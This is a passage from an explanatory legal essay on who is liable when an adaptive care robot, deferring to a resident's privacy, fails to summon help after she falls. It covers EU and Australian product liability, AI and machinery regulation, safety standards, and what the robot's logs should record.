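The same test is hard to apply to a robot that adapts to individuals. Suppose Ruth's neighbour understands the risk and asks the robot to wait an hour before calling anyone if she falls. She then falls and is badly hurt, and the robot waits as she asked. A court could still find the robot defective, because the test is what the public expects, a warning can't make an unsafe product safe, and she can't sign away her right to compensation. The court might instead decide that the public expects care robots to respect informed choices. Until courts rule on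 this, a cautious manufacturer will offer only short delays, and residents will have less freedom to take risks than the law on care allows.

The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files, but not an invasion of privacy by itself. A company that only wants to avoid claims therefore has a reason to make the robot go straight in, as it does under negligence law.

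### Behaviour the robot learned after its sale

Suppose the robot called a nurse after two minutes when it was new, but Ruth told it to wait so often that it learned to wait all night. Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. The manufacturer could argue that the robot learned the habit later, from Ruth. Her lawyer could reply that a robot able to learn such a habit was defective from the start.

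The new directive mostly supports Ruth's lawyer. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it does. The manufacturer can't defend itself by saying the defect appeared later if the defect came from software still under its control, and being able to send updates counts as control. It might escape liability, though, if the danger arose because the home never installed a safety update that the manufacturer had supplied.

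Learning can make the robot a new product in law, which restarts the ten-year period for claims, but only if it changes the robot substantially. Unless product-safety rules set a different test, a change is substantial if it alters the robot's performance, purpose or type, makes the robot more dangerous, and wasn't foreseen by the manufacturer in the original risk assessment. Ordinary adaptation probably doesn't qualify, because a value-sensing robot is meant to adapt.

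Manufacturers keep an important defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It would be hard to use here, since researchers have published plenty of work on how robots misread people. Some countries also exclude it. Finland does so generally, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of how countries are adopting the new rules.

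### Proving what happened

Ruth doesn't know what the robot calculated while she was on the floor. The directive gives her some help:

- Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in a form she can understand.
- The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose this evidence, if the robot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
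- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even with the evidence, she has to show only that a defect is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The manufacturer can still rebut each presumption, for example by showing that the robot did call at 8.02 and nobody came.

None of this helps Ruth against the care home. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's careless use of AI had caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while centre-right members opposed more regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal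 with Brando Benifei, one of the members who want new legislation. Without the directive, Ruth could find it easier to sue the manufacturer than the home, even if the manager's setting caused most of the harm.

The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so a robot already in Ruth's home stays under the old ones. Countries also had to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many were late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and five with no known public progress. Germany's new law covers software and AI from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). If a country misses the deadline,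 Ruth generally couldn't enforce the directive directly against a private manufacturer, but courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive where possible.

### The position in Australia

Under the Australian Consumer Law, a manufacturer is also liable without fault if a safety defect in its goods injures someone, and goods include computer software. But the manufacturer has a defence if the defect didn't exist when it supplied the goods, and the law has no special rule for products that learn. Ruth's lawyer would have to argue that the robot was defective from the start because it could learn to ignore an emergency. This is a good argument, but it leaves more room for dispute than the European rules do.

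Australia also has no equivalent of the European presumption for complex technology. Ruth could ask the court to order the manufacturer to hand over documents, but she would then have to prove the defect on the balance of probabilities. Her negligence claim against the home might well be stronger, because sending each unanswered alert to another phone is a cheap precaution, and the home knew that Ruth had diabetes and lived alone behind a closed door.

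### Machine, medical device or high-risk AI?

Safety regulation applies before anyone gets hurt, but it also affects liability, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that the robot was defective. Which rules apply depends largely on what the manufacturer intends the robot to do.

A robot with powered moving parts normally counts as machinery. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires machines whose behaviour evolves to stay within a defined task and space. People must be able to correct them at all times, and their safety software must be able to record data about its decisions. The limit on movement wouldn't have helped Ruth, because a robot standing in the corridor is within its permitted space, but the records might show why it stayed there.

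A robot is a medical device under EU law if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as monitoring or treating a disease. A robot that only carries tablets along a corridor probably isn't one, but it probably would be if the manufacturer sold it for monitoring Ruth's diabetes or adjusting her doses.

The AI Act's strictest rules for permitted systems apply to high-risk AI. The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and changed how it treats machinery.

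Under its new definition, a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Software that only assists users or adds convenience doesn't count just because it is in a machine. The part of Ruth's robot that protects her privacy should count as a safety component, because its failure left her on the floor after she fell. But it looks like a convenience in ordinary use, so a manufacturer could be tempted to describe it as one.

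According to the law firm Cooley, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The European Union text lists the articles the Commission must carry over, mainly on manufacturers' duties such as managing risks, keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. The list does not include Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign trained people to oversee it. Unless Ruth's robot is high-risk for another reason, such as reading emotions, her home may have no duty under the AI Act to supervise it, though the home would still have its ordinary duty of care.

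| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The new product liability rules, for robots that reach the market from then on |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, and the matching requirements for machinery |
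| 2 August 2030 | The AI Act's rules for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Where the AI Act does apply directly, a robot model already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers new units of the same model, so a private care home could still buy exempt robots years later.

### What the standards ask for

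Manufacturers also work to technical standards. The main one for Ruth's robot is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), which was still the current edition in June 2026. It covers mobile servant robots like hers, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. Manufacturers have to design out hazards, add protective measures and give users safety information until the remaining risk is acceptable.

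The standard mostly concerns physical dangers such as collisions, but it also treats incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard. A manufacturer can make the decisions more reliable or limit the harm that a wrong one does. Limiting the harm is much easier at Ruth's door. Nobody can guarantee that the robot will understand her, but programming it to call a nurse after two minutes without an answer is fairly simple.

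A second edition, ISO's *Robotics*, was awaiting final approval in June 2026. It extends to service robots in professional and commercial use but excludes medical applications, so a robot sold to manage Ruth's diabetes could fall outside it.

*Robots and robotic devices* (2023), the current edition of BS 8611 from Britain's standards body, BSI, is a guide to finding and reducing ethical hazards over a robot's whole life. It includes psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones, so it should cover a person's embarrassment when a robot walks in on them and a resident's loneliness when nurses stop visiting. It is only guidance, so a manufacturer can ignore it without breaking the law, but a court might still use it as evidence of what a careful company would have considered.

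### Hackers and codes of conduct

Someone outside the home could also make the robot behave badly. In the 2020 study, Poulsen and colleagues interviewed 32 people but analysed only the 17 interviews with LGBTIQ+ elders. They grouped these under privacy, safe systems, internet connectivity and what makes people feel secure. One man imagined being "terrified to do anything, because who's watching me?" A 66-year-old woman was happy to talk to a robot but didn't want it connected to the internet.

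Poulsen and colleagues argue that professional codes haven't kept up with these robots. Nurses and engineers have separate codes, but a care robot does some of the work of both. A nurse's promise of confidentiality doesn't bind the company that carries the robot's video calls. They therefore recommend that the codes of both developers and carers cover cybersecurity, because people rather than machines are responsible for it. Developers' codes should also cover what happens after installation, when the robot adapts to its user.

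The interviews are good evidence that people worry about hacking and surveillance. They don't show that better professional codes would reduce either, since the participants talked about their fears and experiences, not about how developers behave. A nurse who breaks her professional code can lose her registration, but most software engineers don't need to be registered. Recommending better codes made more sense in 2020, when, according to the study, no binding law set a safety baseline for designers of healthcare robots. In the EU, a security weakness can now make a product defective, and the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker.

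In the study's call-screening example, a hacker intercepts the video of a man who hasn't come out, and the robot then blocks the blackmail call. Product liability would do little for him, even if the company running the video link had failed to encrypt it properly. He couldn't claim under the directive merely because someone had learned his secret; he would need a medically recognised psychological injury. He could also claim under data-protection law, which can compensate distress.

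Screening calls also creates a new security risk, because the robot has to store his friends' faces and a list of the people he trusts. A hacker who stole this information would know whom to tell.

### What the robot should record

To find out which fault left Ruth on the floor, an investigator would need to know:

- what the robot sensed, including when it knocked, whether it detected a reply and whether its sensors were working
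- what it believed about her values, how confident it was and what evidence it had
- which rule it applied and which other actions it rejected
- which versions of the software and rules were running
- who had changed a setting, when and why
- which alerts it sent, who received them and what they did

Suppose the log shows that the robot assigned a 96% probability to Ruth putting privacy first, because on 40 evenings she had asked it to wait, and that a manager had changed the waiting time to "all night" in March. The inference was reasonable, but the manager's setting left her on the floor. If the log instead shows an alert at 8.02 that nobody opened, the investigator should look at staffing and how often the robot had raised false alarms.

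The robot also has to save a copy of its rankings and settings when it makes an important decision. Otherwise, by the time anyone examines it, it may have learned from later events and no longer behave as it did then.

These records conflict with the privacy that Ruth values so much. Nobody knows in advance which night will matter, so the robot has to record all of them. The log would show when she slept, how long she spent in the bathroom and who came to see her. If a man has told nobody he is gay, a log entry explaining why the robot kept a visitor out could reveal it to a manager or a courtroom. Under the directive, the manufacturer can also ask the court to make the injured person disclose evidence.

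Deleting the records quickly protects Ruth's privacy but could ruin her claim. She has three years to sue, counted from when she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is liable. If the robot lawfully erases its log after 30 days, the manufacturer has no log to disclose, and a court might not hold its absence against the company. A company could therefore advertise fast deletion as a privacy feature and also benefit from the loss of evidence against it.

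The Machinery Regulation only partly solves this. Manufacturers must ensure that data on safety-related decisions is kept for a year, but only so they can show authorities that the machine complies. Courts may have to decide whether an injured resident can also use the data.

Keeping different records for different lengths of time would help. Changes to settings and unanswered alerts reveal much more about the staff than about Ruth, so the home could keep them for years. The robot could overwrite sound and images after a day or two unless someone reports an incident, in which case it would lock them. Its conclusions about her values are almost as private as the recordings, but an investigator needs them. The robot could store them in encrypted form and release them only with her permission, her representative's if she can't decide, or a court order.

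This would have preserved the evidence from Ruth's ten hours on the floor, because the nurse would have reported the injury that morning. It would work less well for gradual harm. If a robot wrongly concluded that a resident disliked visitors and discouraged them for six months, there would be no accident to report, and the recordings that could show the mistake would no longer exist.
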